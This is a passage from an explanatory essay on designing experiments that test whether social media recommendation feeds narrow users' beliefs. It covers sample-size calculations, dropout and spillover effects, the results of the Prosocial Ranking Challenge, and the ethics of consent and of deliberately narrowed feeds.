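| **Knows the opposing reasons** | Informed disagreement | Echo chamber |
| **Doesn't know them** | Epistemic bubble | Both a bubble and an echo chamber |

If Dan's views on immigration don't change after he watches liberal videos, his place in this table would show whether he considered the arguments or distrusted the people making them.

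### How many people the study needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference between the groups in SD units. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because $d$ is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

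The formula counts only people who answer the final survey, and many drop out. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds on three platforms. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants (40%) completed the final survey.

People also don't always use the feed they are assigned. In the seven-week experiment on X, about 85% said they had mostly complied, and 89% of those who ran the browser extension were on the right setting. Suppose 15% of each group uses the other group's feed throughout. Then 85% of one group and 15% of the other have the personalised feed, a difference of 70 percentage points. A true effect of 0.12 would be measured as 0.084, and researchers would need about twice as many people to detect it as they would with full compliance.

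| True effect | Needed per group at the end | Recruits per group if 40% finish | Recruits if 15% also use the wrong feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 2,700 | 5,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 15,700 | 32,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 98,000 | 200,000 |

The same calculation applies to lock-in. If the always-on group stays at 0.12 and the on-then-off group falls to 0.06, detecting the difference of 0.06 takes about 4,360 people per group.

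Recruiting more people can't fix the bias that arises if different kinds of people drop out of each group. On X, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. To match the two groups, researchers would have to remove 2.3% of the people who stayed in the group with fewer dropouts, and they don't know which ones. If answers follow a bell curve, removing the most conservative 2.3% lowers the average by 0.055 standard deviations, and removing the most liberal 2.3% raises it by as much. In the worst case, the difference in dropout could create or hide an effect of 0.05. Gauthier and colleagues ran a check of this kind and concluded that dropouts did not explain their main results, but an experiment looking for an effect of 0.02 could tolerate much less bias.

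Asking the same questions at the start and the end reduces the number of people a study needs, because researchers can adjust for each person's initial answers. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls to $1-0.8^2$, or 36%, of the figure in the table. Detecting an effect of 0.02 then requires about 14,100 people per group at the end.

### What the Prosocial Ranking Challenge covers

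The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the closest existing experiment to this one in length and number of platforms. It tested five ranking methods, three of them chosen by judges in a competition for methods that might improve how people treat each other. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. One method moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and another also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. The last added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum. A control group kept the usual rankings.

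Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). It fell most with added news (0.044) and with the method that also moved hostile posts down (0.042), but the estimates were too imprecise to show reliable differences between methods. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, but that estimate on its own was not quite distinguishable from zero. The experiment was also too small to detect such an effect reliably. Its standard error was 0.012, so only effects of 0.034 or more had at least an 80% chance of being detected. Estimates that reach significance in such experiments tend to be too large.

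The result is indirect evidence about narrowing because it shows that a different ranking can slightly reduce hostility, but not that the usual ranking caused it. The added news exposed people to sources they might not have chosen, which resembles diffusion, yet they did no better on a quiz about recent headlines. The main outcomes did not include policy opinions, knowledge of the other side's reasons or trust in particular sources.

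By the last survey, in January 2025, participants had seen the altered feeds for roughly three to four months. Stray, Baker and colleagues think this was long enough for the effects to settle, because users usually adapt to a new ranking in about three months. However, they surveyed participants only twice after the changes began, just before the election and well after it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. That could be true while the change stays in place, but nobody surveyed participants after the extension was gone, so the experiment can't show lock-in.

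| Part of the design | Closest existing study of real users | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to exposure | The news videos that an extension played in the background on YouTube | More than a few weeks of data |
| Always on or always off | The users Twitter kept on its old timeline from 2016 | A survey of beliefs |
| On then off | Gauthier and colleagues | People who experienced both changes |
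| Crossed resets | None of the experiments on feeds | Both resets |
| Choices elsewhere | The chronological-feed experiment on Instagram | A test of whether tastes carry over |
| Several platforms for months | Stray, Baker and colleagues | Phones, and a survey after the changes ended |

The Challenge also shows what such a study costs outsiders. The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or about $107 for each person who completed the last survey. Social media advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, so the team turned to market research firms and used up most of their capacity for several weeks. At $107 per person, three groups of 14,100 would cost about $4.5 million. A platform could assign new users to groups at sign-up and pay only for the surveys.

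The data already collected may yield more results, because the team has not yet analysed the text of the 196 million posts and comments that the extension recorded. The team plans to publish an anonymised version of the data. Some members are also building recommenders for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Researchers who run the recommender themselves could switch it off and erase its user profiles without asking a company.

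### Effects that pass between people

Randomly assigning individuals to different feeds works only if each person's feed affects no one else. If a calmer feed makes a participant post calmer things, her friends in the control group see those posts, and the two groups become more alike.

Suppose a new ranking directly shifts each user by 0.02, and everyone also moves by half of the average shift among the people around them. If all users get the ranking, the total shift is 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04. If a random half of users get it, the average shift is 0.02, so everyone moves by 0.01 because of other people. Users with the new ranking then move by 0.03 in total and the rest by 0.01. The measured difference between the groups would be 0.02, half the shift that would occur if everyone got the new ranking.

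Changes in what people post cause the same problem. A politician won't write differently because a few thousand scattered followers have a new ranking, but might if every voter had it. Stray, Baker and colleagues say their design can't estimate such effects. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because users who become less polarized would share less polarizing material and creators would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but creators might learn to write hostile posts that the software rates as constructive, so the full effect could be smaller.

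To measure these effects, researchers can randomly assign whole communities. On a social network, a community could be a cluster of users who mostly follow each other. Assigning clusters would capture what spreads between friends but not changes made by national newspapers, whose readers belong to many clusters. A region with its own language, politicians and news outlets would be better for studying supply.

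The cost is high because people in one community resemble each other and live through the same events. If $m$ is the number of people surveyed in each community and $\rho$ the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 people per community and $\rho$ at only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so detecting an effect of 0.02 would take 431,000 people per group instead of 39,200. Surveying more people in each community hardly helps, because a community can never provide more information than $1/\rho$, or 100, independent people. If researchers divided the 50 American states into two groups of 25, each group would provide at most as much information as 2,500 independent people, and the experiment could not reliably detect an effect below about 0.08. Researchers could reduce the problem by using earlier surveys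 of the same places to adjust for lasting differences between them.

A mixed design would measure both kinds of effect. Some communities would keep the old ranking, while in others a random half of users would get the new one. Users in the second group of communities who keep the old ranking have the same ranking as everyone in the first group, so any difference between them must have come through other people or through the supply of content.

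### Consent and deliberately narrowed feeds

Most of this study wouldn't make anyone's feed worse than usual. New users with the personalised feed see what the app would have shown them anyway, apart from the random slots, and the plain feed isn't personalised. The study can therefore test whether ordinary recommendations narrow people's beliefs without the researchers narrowing anyone's feed.

An experiment that deliberately narrows feeds could also show how much harm a more extreme recommender would do. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers should perhaps only make feeds milder. But adding and removing material may not have opposite effects, so an experiment with milder feeds may reveal little about more extreme ones. Narrowing feeds is harder to justify ethically when the possible harm is lock-in than when it is a passing mood. Researchers normally promise to end a harmful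 treatment, but if lock-in is real, ending the treatment won't undo the harm, and they can't rule that out beforehand because it is what they are testing.

Researchers have exposed participants to some risk for short periods. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts to people's feeds on X for a week. Liu and colleagues used slanted feeds for a single session. They chose gun control and the minimum wage as topics partly because white nationalism, videos supporting the Islamic State and vaccine scepticism raised serious ethical problems. A longer experiment could narrow harmless tastes, for example by giving Ruth only cooking videos for several months. It would test the loop between taste and recommendations but not the distrust that sustains an echo chamber.

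Even well-meant changes can have downsides. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants' reports of their experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore monitor well-being during a study and decide in advance how large a decline would make them stop it.

Consent also affects what researchers can learn. The Challenge told recruits that it would make "small changes to which content you see" but not which changes each person would get. If Dan knew that the app was adding liberal videos to test whether he would become more liberal, he might resist their influence or give the answers he thought the researchers wanted. A fair compromise is to describe all the possible changes beforehand, including any that might affect political views, and tell people afterwards which changes they got.

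Dan's consent doesn't cover the friends whose posts he stops seeing, and an experiment on a whole region can't realistically get consent from everyone it affects. In January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of 689,003 users' feeds for a week without asking for their specific consent, and the journal that published the results later issued an expression of concern. A regional study should at least have independent ethical review, a public announcement and an easy way to opt out, and it should avoid election campaigns, when even a small shift in opinion could change the result.
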